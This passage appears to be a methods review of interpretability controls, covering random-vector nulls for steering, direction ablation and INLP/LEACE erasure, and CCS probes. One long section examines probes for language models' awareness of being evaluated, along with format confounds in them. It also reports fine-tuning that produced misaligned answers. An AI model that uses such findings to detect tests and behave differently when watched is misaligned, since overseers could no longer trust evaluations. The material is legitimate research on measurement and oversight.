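These results are weaker evidence that the vectors don't represent the concepts, because the problem may be with the autoencoder features. An autoencoder can split one concept across several features, and the feature with the right label may not be the one that matters for behaviour. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and found only a weak rank correlation, 0.298, between how interpretable an autoencoder was and how well it steered. Autoencoders also learn to reconstruct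 whole activations, while many steering vectors are differences between activations. A difference can contain a negative amount of a feature, which most sparse autoencoders can't represent.

Structural Specificity Testing would be more convincing with a positive control, like the French direction in *SteerCheck*. For example, a researcher could add a known concept feature to a realistic amount of noise and check whether the procedure recovers it.

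### One random vector is not a null distribution

Some recent steering papers use very few random directions. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it changes the relations between characters. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct along the probe's direction while it wrote, with 100 stories per condition. As a control, they drew one random vector perpendicular to the probe's direction and used it throughout. The table gives the change in the share of social events at the two highest strengths, in percentage points:

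| | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Steering away from social events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| One random vector | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The random vector clearly had an effect at strength 16, where its 95% confidence interval ran from −11.2 to −1.9. But that interval reflects only variation between stories. The 100 stories give a fairly good estimate of this vector's effect but almost no information about other random vectors, which might typically change the share by 2 points or by 20. A null distribution made from a single random vector can't give a p-value below 1/2.

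The choice of random vector also affects the comparisons. This one lowered the share of social events, so steering towards them looks better against the random vector (+23.7 points at strength 16) than against no steering (+17.1). The reverse of the vector was equally likely to have been drawn. If it had raised the share by 6.6 points, the advantage would have been only 10.5. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their vector is a limited control that doesn't characterise arbitrary directions. Giving each of the 100 stories its own random vector would have averaged over directions without requiring more text. Estimating how much the vectors' effects differ would require several stories per vector.

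Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, draw a stronger conclusion from a similar control. They built directions for three reasons why Qwen3-4B should decline to answer: the question is ambiguous, concerns something the model doesn't know, or is harmful. They report that random vectors have no effect on how often the model declines. The paper doesn't state how many random vectors they drew, but its notation suggests one for each reason at each layer.

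Across three reasons and about 35 layers, that would make roughly a hundred draws. They show no clear pattern, which is reasonable evidence that a typical random direction does little. At any one layer, though, each learned direction is compared with only one random vector, and the paper highlights the layers where steering works best. A fair null would select the best layers for random directions in the same way and compare the largest effects.

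The effects were less specific in a more demanding comparison, which steers with the direction for one reason and measures how often the model declines for the others. The directions for unknown facts and for harmful requests each changed how often the model declined for the other two reasons. In one case, the model was asked who played a film character it hadn't recognised, and subtracting the direction for harmful requests led it to invent an actress. The cosines between the three directions were 0.09 to 0.19 at the layers where steering worked best. In *SteerCheck*, directions with an average cosine of 0.12 had 54% of the full effect, compared with 29% for those near 0, so even cosines this small may be enough for one direction to produce part of another's effect.

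## Does removing a direction show that the model needs it?

To test whether a model needs a concept, researchers often fit a probe for it, ablate the probe's direction while the model runs, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating random directions. They take a large drop as evidence that the model relies on the concept, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the concept from the activations, which it often fails to do.

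### Refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* tests this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations. Most of its models are small networks with four layers and 128 activations per token, including transformers and Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. In the Parity task, the network is given a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the Dyck task, it is given brackets and outputs how many are still open.

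On Dyck, a probe on the transformer's first layer had an accuracy of 1.000, and a new probe also scored 1.000 after the first probe's direction was ablated. On Parity, probe accuracy at Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 trained networks. Yet ablating the probe's direction reduced the Dyck transformer's accuracy on the task itself by close to a third.

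A small example from the paper explains how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two activations that both equal the answer y, which is +1 or −1, so h = (y, y). A probe that reads only the first activation has the direction (1, 0), and ablating it leaves (0, y). The old probe now outputs 0 for every input, but a new probe can read y from the second activation without error. The effect on the model depends on which copy its later layers read:

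- If they read the first, accuracy falls to chance, although y is still in the activations.
- If they read the second, accuracy doesn't change, although the model depends on y completely.

A zero drop is therefore no evidence that the model can do without y. A large drop does show that the model relies on the first activation, but y was still present, so the drop can't be due to losing y. The first activation might also carry something else that the model needs.

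Ablating a direction can also leave accuracy unchanged because it barely changes the activations. Probes trained on standardised activations can put large weights on activations that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on Parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and ablating it removed only 0.02% of the model's accuracy above chance.

*Refit the Probe* also ablates random directions matched to the variance of the probe's direction. Ablating these removes at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance in all 32 cases, so the amount of variance removed probably doesn't explain the damage from ablating the probe's direction. The match may be loose, since it uses the 200 closest of 10,000 random directions, and few random directions have as much variance as a typical probe direction. Either way, this control supports the claim that the damage is specific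 to the probe's direction, but it can't show that the model needs the concept, because the concept is still readable.

### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

If removing one direction isn't enough, we can keep going until no linear probe works. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced this procedure as iterative nullspace projection (INLP), to stop classifiers from using protected attributes:

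1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project its direction out of every activation vector. If the property has several classes, the probe has one direction for each, and this step removes them all.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than guessing the most common class.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what BERT needs to predict words. They erased a grammatical property from the final layer and measured how well the model could still predict each word of a sentence. The intact model does this with 94% accuracy when the words are visible. Removing hundreds of directions will damage a model whatever those directions encode, so they compared each erasure with removing the same number of random directions.

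| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

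A probe could identify the starts of phrases far better than guessing (59%), but erasing them did no harm, so the model apparently doesn't use them at this layer. Coarse parts of speech seem to matter, because erasing them lost 28 more points than the random control did. The evidence for dependency labels is weak, because erasing them lost 87 points and removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activation space lost 82.

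Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%, so erasing dependency labels had also removed other information. But recovery is only modest evidence that an erasure removed nothing else, because adding the labels to intact activations also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points.

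### Equal dimension, not an equal number of directions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these erasures with INLP and with two methods that remove far fewer directions. For each class, mean projection removes the difference between its mean activation and the mean of all other examples. LEACE also works from the labels, but erases the property with the smallest possible change to the activations. The table gives word accuracy in percent, first after the erasure and then after removing as many random directions:

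| Property | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 / 4.7 (779 directions) | 79.5 / 94.0 (41) | 86.8 / 93.7 (41) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 (765) | 65.4 / 93.9 (45) | 71.0 / 94.0 (45) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 (240) | 86.9 / 94.1 (12) | 90.2 / 94.0 (12) |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more damage than erasing with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish that those properties matter for word prediction.

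However, the random control removed more of the activation space than INLP did. BERT's activation space has 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing. The remaining 4.7% accuracy is probably what the model gets by predicting the same word every time. INLP's directions overlap much more. In a version of the experiment with masked words, removing 738 of them reduced the dimension of the activations by only 425. A fair control for that version would have removed a random 425-dimensional subspace.

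The results are clearer with the other two methods, mean projection and LEACE. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech with 45 directions lowered BERT's score by 29 points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE, whereas removing 45 random directions hardly affects it. Afterwards, new probes scored less than 4 points above guessing the most common tag. Most of the 82 points that Elazar and colleagues' model lost were therefore probably due to the removal of other information.

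The size of the drop also depends on the erasure method. New probes for dependency labels scored the same 14.3% after mean projection and after LEACE, but mean projection lowered word accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 7.3 for LEACE. These figures come from single runs.

### When one direction is enough

Ablating a single direction can erase a two-class property if we choose the right direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when all classes have the same mean activation, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as the one used in logistic regression. A linear probe's average output on a class equals its output at the class mean, so if the means are equal, the average outputs are too. With a convex loss, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss.

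Ablating the difference-in-means direction makes the two means equal, because their whole difference lies along it. A probe's direction usually differs from this one, because probes give more weight to less noisy activations. Suppose the two copies of y in the earlier example have independent noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The best linear probe weights them nine to one, and after we ablate its direction, a new probe is still right more than 99% of the time. A new probe is at chance if we instead ablate the difference in means, which weights the copies equally.

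The warning in *Refit the Probe* therefore applies to directions taken from probes, and much less to difference-in-means directions for two-class properties. The experiments in that paper removed up to 256 directions to erase parity, when a single difference-in-means direction might have done it with far less damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports this. In its experiments, one mean projection prevented linear probes from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and disturbed the rest of the space less. Refitting a probe on new examples is still worthwhile, because removing the difference between the class means in one sample won't make them exactly equal in another.

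*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can remain informative when the class means are equal. A refitted probe's AUROC can therefore be well away from 0.5 even after a complete linear erasure. Suppose every negative example projects to 0, while positive examples project to −1 three times out of four and to 3 otherwise. Both means are 0, but a negative example outranks a positive one 75% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.25.

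### What erasure cost the models

*Refit the Probe* uses INLP to remove whole subspaces from its running models and compares the damage with that from removing random subspaces of equal dimension. It measures damage as the share of above-chance accuracy lost. On Parity, where chance is 50%, a loss of 0.71 would lower a perfect model's accuracy to 64.5%.

According to the paper's main text, ablating single directions reduced the small networks' performance by at most 0.049 on Parity and on a third task, composing permutations, but an appendix lists larger drops on Parity, 0.19 for Mamba and 0.32 for the transformer. Removing whole subspaces reduced performance by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces. In two pretrained models fine-tuned on Parity, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, removing subspaces reduced performance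 by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces.

These results reverse the conclusion that the readable directions don't matter, but the choice of layer made a large loss likely. Most of the small networks make parity readable only in their last layer, and the pretrained models do so in their last two or three. Only a normalisation step and a linear output layer follow the last layer, so if parity can't be read linearly there, the output layer will almost certainly fail. The losses in the pretrained models also varied widely between fine-tuning runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19, and the erasures were incomplete, since new probes still scored 0.54 and 0.64.

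The small transformer on Dyck is a better test because the number of open brackets can already be read from its first layer. Removing 32 of the 128 dimensions there reduced performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for a random subspace. Removing 100 random dimensions reduced performance by 0.59, so the comparison is much less informative at that size. The pretrained Pythia model on Dyck has the same problem, since removing 256 random directions out of 768 reduced performance by 0.42.

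### What linear erasure leaves behind

Erasing 23 directions in one small Mamba network left a new probe at 51.4% but did not reduce the network's accuracy on Parity. Linear erasure can leave information that a later nonlinear step makes readable again. For example, suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, 1) when the answer is "even", and (3, 1) or (−3, 1) when it is "odd", with equal probability. Both classes have the mean (0, 1), so a linear probe is useless. If the network then scales each vector to length 1, the second entry becomes 0.71 for "even" and 0.32 for "odd", and a linear output layer can tell them apart. The final normalisation may have done something similar in the Mamba network, though the paper doesn't test this.

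BERT's later layers can also recover erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers may have recovered the information from nonlinear traces.

Erasing a property nonlinearly is much harder than erasing it linearly. *Refit the Probe* cites an earlier attempt that blocked one kind of nonlinear probe but not another. So even if performance doesn't drop after linear erasure, the model may still use the property in nonlinear form. A large drop is also ambiguous, because INLP removes whatever predicts the labels, including correlated properties.

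### Controls that the model uses

Even a random subspace of equal dimension can be too weak a control, because the model may hardly use it. In Nadaf's experiment on fine-tuning with bad advice, removing a random subspace had only 0.7% of the effect of removing the persona subspace. But the random subspace contains a much smaller share of the activations' squared length than the persona subspace. Nadaf acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of removing the persona subspace from the effect of removing any subspace the model uses.

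Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and reused it in three training runs, so the results show how much the outcome varies between runs but not between random subspaces.

This design especially needs a control subspace that the model uses about as much as the persona subspace. Nadaf removed the persona subspace during fine-tuning but restored it for the evaluation, so the model was evaluated on activations unlike those it had trained on. This mismatch is tiny for a random subspace but could be large for one that the model uses. It might explain part of the result, including why the model no longer gave even the narrow bad advice in its training data. When Nadaf instead removed the persona subspace from an already fine-tuned model as it generated answers, the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace left it at 28.2%. The trained model therefore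 depends on the persona subspace much less than the main result suggests, unless removing it during generation is a weaker intervention.

A researcher could match a control for use in several ways:

- Remove a subspace built by the same recipe for another contrast. Nadaf had already built subspaces for writing style and topic, which would have served well.
- Choose random subspaces that contain the same share of the activations' squared length.
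- Choose subspaces whose removal changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, as *SteerCheck* does for steering.

The matching mustn't use the behaviour under test, or it would remove the very difference that the experiment is looking for.

Elazar and colleagues ran a control of this sort by applying INLP to probes trained on Hewitt and Liang's control task. This removed directions that identify words, and it hurt word prediction more than removing random directions did, but less than erasing the real grammatical properties. They consider the control unsuitable because word identity is central to predicting words and correlated with parts of speech, so a drop would be little evidence about whether the grammatical erasure was valid. That is a good reason not to expect a drop of zero. But because the model clearly uses word identity, the control is also a more demanding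 comparison than random directions, and erasing the grammatical properties still had a larger effect.

### Ablating a direction fitted to permuted labels

Another option is to refit the probe on permuted labels and ablate the resulting direction, as Zhao did with the despair-to-compassion scores in the Qwen model described earlier. Results were similar in four other models. Ablating the real direction lowered the R² of a refitted probe by 0.29 to 0.37, while ablating a direction fitted to permuted scores changed it by at most 0.003.

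The shuffled-label control uses the same activations and regression as the real direction, so unlike isotropic directions, it can rule out the possibility that any direction produced by this procedure would do the same damage. *What Would Falsify It?* draws a similar distinction for interventions on a running model, between covariance-matched directions, which test whether any direction with typical geometry changes the result, and shuffled-label directions, which test whether the fitting procedure alone does.

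A permuted-label direction isn't matched to the real one for how much the model uses it, however, and Zhao's carried substantially less variance. Regression with a weak penalty tends to fit noise along the axes with the least variance, so ablating the resulting direction may barely change the activations. Difference-in-means directions built from permuted labels are usually a stricter control because they favour high-variance axes.

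Zhao also measures the score of a new probe rather than a model's behaviour, so the experiment can't show that any model needs the direction. It is another refitting test, with a less extreme result than the one in *Refit the Probe*. In the sentence-embedding model BGE, R² fell from 0.791 to 0.499, or 63% of its original value. The F1 score of a classifier for seven ordered levels of the same scale fell only from 0.712 to 0.673. To test whether a model needs the direction, a researcher would have to ablate the real and permuted directions in a running language model and compare the outputs.

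## Does the direction follow the concept or the prompts used to find it?

A difference-in-means direction includes every average difference between the two sets of prompts, even those the researcher didn't intend. For example, *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a probe meant to detect a model's awareness of being monitored. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the author deleted a single tag from the prompts, but barely changed when the author deleted a random stretch of text of the same length.

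Suppose every evaluation prompt opens with the same paragraph, and the mean activation on these prompts differs from the mean on the other prompts by c + w, where c comes from the idea of being tested and w from the paragraph's wording. Adding more questions under the same paragraph doesn't change w. Random vectors and shuffled labels don't isolate w either, because neither null changes the prompts. A researcher can instead rewrite the paragraph in several ways, which changes w but keeps c, or build a direction from a contrast that lacks the concept, which leaves something like w without c.

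### Do larger models recognise tests better?

The choice of prompts has mattered most in a dispute about evaluation awareness. The method for finding the direction comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B questions such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, and filled in either "Yes" or "No" as the answer. The direction is the average difference in activations between the two answers. It achieved an AUROC of 0.816 on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels prompts as testing or deployment.

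Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the score rises with size according to a power law. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, and cited reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen models and found no power law. In Qwen2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered. In Google's Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion.

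Both studies took their contrast questions from Nguyen and colleagues, so each side of the dispute relies on one set of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues had tried six sets on the same model and got AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829. That range is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst of Manek's four smallest Qwen models.

### One evaluation framing, three trends

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much the wording matters. Noël wrote six paragraphs that present a prompt as part of an evaluation, such as a benchmark or a red-team exercise, and six that present it as ordinary use, giving 36 possible pairs. Both framings in a pair were wrapped around the same task text. Noël built a direction from each pair in four Qwen2.5 models and scored it on the same 400 testing and deployment prompts as the earlier studies. The score is the AUROC's largest distance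 from 0.5 at any layer, so 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

The pairs in this table share an evaluation framing, in which overseers watch the session live. Only the deployment framing changes:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
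| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative.

A correlation across only four models can easily be extreme. The −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three scored within 0.002 of one another. The changes of sign are also weak evidence on their own, because Noël calculates that if every slope were pure noise, there would still be a 0.83 probability that all six evaluation framings had deployment partners of both signs. Noël's better evidence comes from randomly splitting the test prompts in half and recomputing all 36 slopes on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples. The trend for a given pair of framings is therefore reproducible on new test prompts, but this doesn't show whether it would hold for other models.

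Noël repeated the experiment on two more families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters:

| Family | Sizes | Range of correlations | Share positive | Variance due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

Every family has some framings that give a positive trend and some that give a negative one, but most give a positive trend, including five of the six in OLMo-2. Scores may well tend to rise with model size, and a single framing may be too unreliable to show it.

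### How similar are the directions?

Noël built two directions from the same framings but different task texts, and their cosine was 0.9995. This follows from the design, because identical task text on both sides cancels out and leaves little except the framings. Even a direction built from a single task text had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction built from all of them. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.375.

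The second figure is more informative. Noël reports that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all of them, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. Two directions with no framing in common should therefore have a cosine of about 0.27. The average cosine is higher because some pairs share one framing. Random directions would have cosines near 0, so the framings have something in common, but most of each direction comes from its own wording.

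The 200 or so questions in the published contrast set, however, vary in wording. The direction from one question had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set. Averaging over the questions therefore removes some of the effect of wording, so Noël's figures may overstate the problem for the published directions.

Directions for other concepts also depend on the prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors computed from the same datasets with different prompt formats, and reports cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. But the vectors tended to work well or badly on the same datasets, so a low cosine doesn't imply that two vectors have unrelated effects.

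In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France." For simple facts, the probe's direction when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement was almost perpendicular to its direction without that request. Differently worded requests gave closely aligned directions, so the direction depended much more on whether the prompt asked for a judgement than on its exact wording. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on statements containing "not". It ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, which testing on more affirmative statements would not have revealed.

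### Why more test prompts don't help

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Four of Noël's scores illustrate the idea:

| | Private chat | Agent at work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.242 | 0.170 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.188 | 0.217 | 0.203 |
| Average | 0.215 | 0.194 | 0.204 |

The two models have almost the same average. If the framing shifted both models equally, the smaller one's score with the chat framing would be its own average plus the chat framing's average minus the overall average, or 0.206 + 0.215 − 0.204 = 0.217. It scores 0.242. All four scores differ from their predictions by 0.025, which is the size of the interaction between model and framing. Squaring the effects gives 0.4% of the variation to the model, 15% to the framing and 84% to the interaction. The interaction is unusually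 strong in these four scores, but the model's share was also tiny in the full Qwen2.5 data, at 0.8%. The ranking of the four models was barely consistent across the 36 pairs of framings. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, was 0.066.

Now suppose we average the scores over k pairs of framings and n blocks of test prompts. The reliability of the ranking is

M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn)),

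where M is the variance between models, F the interaction of model and framing, I the interaction of model and test prompts, and R the rest. More test prompts shrink I/n but leave F/k untouched, and F was 13.4 times as large as I. With one pair of framings and one block, the reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited framings, with the number of test prompts unchanged, would raise it to 0.541.

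In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) describes a similar pattern in simulated data on language models that grade students' writing. Running one prompt five times on one model raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while running two prompts once each on two models raised it to 0.88.

The number of framings needed is uncertain. Noël estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would require nine pairs, assuming models differ as much as Manek's published scores suggest. A calculation that treats the two kinds of framing separately gives 56 evaluation framings. Such different estimates are unsurprising because the main analysis has only four models.

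The answer also depends on which framings count as equivalent. Kishore points out that a paraphrase is a different instrument if it changes what is being measured. Noël's evaluation framings include a public leaderboard and a session under live surveillance, and a model might represent being ranked differently from being watched. Some of the variation between framings may therefore reflect differences in the concept. With close paraphrases, the model would probably have accounted for a larger share of the variance.

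### Directions with no evaluation content

Averaging over framings can't remove a bias that all of them share, or a flaw in the prompts used for scoring. Noël found that a classifier using only counts of individual words could tell the testing prompts from the deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing prompts are multiple-choice questions, with words such as "choices", and the deployment prompts are real requests, with words such as "write". Nguyen and colleagues had compared their probe with classifiers based on prompt length (0.584) and special characters (0.598), but neither captures vocabulary. Noël's classifier learned from the test labels and the probe didn't, so the classifier's higher score doesn't mean the probe relies on words. But a direction that responds only to multiple-choice format could score very well on these prompts.

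Noël used two controls to estimate what a direction with no evaluation content would score:

- **Randomised labels.** These are sign-randomized directions, with a coin flip for each contrast question deciding which answer counts as the evaluation side.
- **Randomised directions.** Each layer gets an isotropic random vector, correlated with its neighbours as strongly as the real directions are.

Both controls use the best layer and ignore the sign of the separation, as the published score does. Their scores are therefore well above chance, unlike those of the random probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, whose AUROCs took the sign into account. When Noël ignored the sign, arbitrary directions had an average AUROC of 0.60 at a single layer, and choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers raises that average further.

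The label-randomised directions scored 70% to 116% of Manek's published values for the four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190 and the null averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how Noël formatted the prompts. Manek's released code contains both formats, with no record of which produced the published results. No model exceeded the null by two standard deviations with both formats; one did with only the first, and two did with only the second.

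*SteerCheck* found that label-randomised directions can be near-copies of the real one. That is less of a concern here because single questions have such low cosines with the full direction. However, Nguyen and colleagues made "(A)" and "(B)" the evaluation answer equally often, and flipping labels at random upsets this balance. The null directions therefore probably contain some of the difference between the two letters, which might help them detect multiple-choice questions. Flipping as many questions with "(A)" as the evaluation answer as with "(B)" would avoid this. A cleaner control would be to subtract one of Noël's deployment framings from another, which would give a direction with similar wording and no evaluation in it.

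Noël repeated the comparison with a refusal direction, scored on harmful and harmless instructions. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 model-concept pairs beat the label-randomised null by two standard deviations. Word counts also separated the harmful instructions from the harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. But the refusal directions had AUROCs near 1, so they had almost no room to beat the null. Failing to beat it is therefore much weaker evidence against them than against the evaluation directions.

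### Which published claims stand?

Noël concludes that the scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues holds after the one correction that was possible. Subtracting what picking the best layer would produce by chance lowered the correlation between score and model size from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël didn't run the label-randomised control, which would have required running all 15 models again. Chaudhary and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so their result was tested on only one set of questions.

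Manek's main claim is that the layer with the highest AUROC moves from late in the network to early as models grow, for example from 97% of the way through Qwen2.5-3B to 2% of the way through the 14-billion-parameter model. But when Noël resampled the test prompts, the position of the best layer typically varied across 26% of the network, and in one model across 83%. Many layers score almost equally well, so the position of the best one can't establish a shift with model size.

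Noël attributes the two studies' disagreement about the trend to their prompts, noting that both published correlations lie within the range from the 36 pairs. This is weak evidence, because that range, −0.99 to +0.94, includes almost every possible correlation. The two studies used the same contrast questions, so the wording of those questions can't explain why they disagree. Differences between the models are a more likely explanation, because the studies' main analyses don't use the same generation of any model family.

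Differences in processing are another possibility. Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing the chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message, substantially changed one model's score. Noël tried 12 ways of processing the prompts and activations, all consistent with the published descriptions, and this choice accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. Two of the released data files also seem to have their rows and columns swapped, and the sign of one published trend depends on which orientation is correct.

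The experiment also weakens the case for leaving out Qwen. If contamination had raised the scores of the small Qwen models, they should have done well with any framing. But they outscored the larger ones in only half of the pairs (18 of 36). This doesn't rule out contamination, but high scores for small models under one framing are not evidence of it.

Noël contacted both groups about the data files, and neither appears to have published a reply. A month later, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) repeated the scaling claim and used the same contrast questions. Singh and Chaudhary also asked models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. Models with under 5 billion parameters cited formatting or artificial-looking details more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for models near 12 billion. If these explanations are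 accurate, a direction from a small model is especially likely to follow the format of the prompts.

None of this shows that models fail to represent being tested, and Noël makes no such claim. Researchers can also study the effect of model size without using a direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses open models' answers to measure how well they detect tests, and reports that AUROC rises by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 to AUROC.

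### Separating the test from its format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose independently in Llama-3.1-8B. One probe learned from the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual user requests. Another learned from four sets of prompts, including user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and casual prompts from a dialogue test. The table gives the percentage of each set that the probes classified as evaluation:

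| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Casual user requests | Rewritten user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe followed the format almost perfectly. Devbunova concludes that the second learned the concept, since it classified the rewritten requests correctly. But its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, and all the casual test prompts were opening lines from one collection of dialogues. A probe could get these results by learning to recognise each source. Training on some sources and testing on others would show whether the direction follows a prompt's purpose rather than its source.

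## Is there only one such direction?

Testing random vectors can't support a claim that only one direction has a given effect. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost never close to another direction with the same effect, even if a hundred such directions exist.

The appropriate test of uniqueness is to search for rival directions, either by refitting under the constraint that the new direction is perpendicular to those already found or by optimising from many random starting points. With either method, the researcher should report the best rival found, its score on held-out data, and its angle to the original. One good rival refutes uniqueness, but a failed search supports it only to the extent that the search could have found a rival if one existed.

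### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a way to find out what a model knows without using labels. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they run the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and save the activations. They subtract the mean "Yes" activation from the first set and the mean "No" activation from the second, so that a probe can't simply detect which word ended the prompt. A linear probe then gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two versions are true. Training minimises the average over questions of

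[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this kind of consistency and that few other features in a language model are likely to have it.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after calibration, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS's advantage over the models' own answers suggests that the activations contain information the answers don't reveal. It doesn't show that the loss singles out one direction. Showing that requires random probes and a search for rival directions.

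### Random probes and twenty rivals

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, scored CCS probes at their random starting values, without training. They averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. CCS doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues had scored each probe by the better of its two labellings. A random probe that gets 25% right therefore counts as 75%, and random probes do well whenever the two classes lie far apart.

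In a reply to Roger, Burns agreed that random probes are a better baseline than 50% accuracy. But Burns pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second one constrained to be perpendicular to the first, and so on for 20 rounds. Accuracy fell only slightly. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. The test used datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%, so harder datasets might have fewer directions that work about as well.

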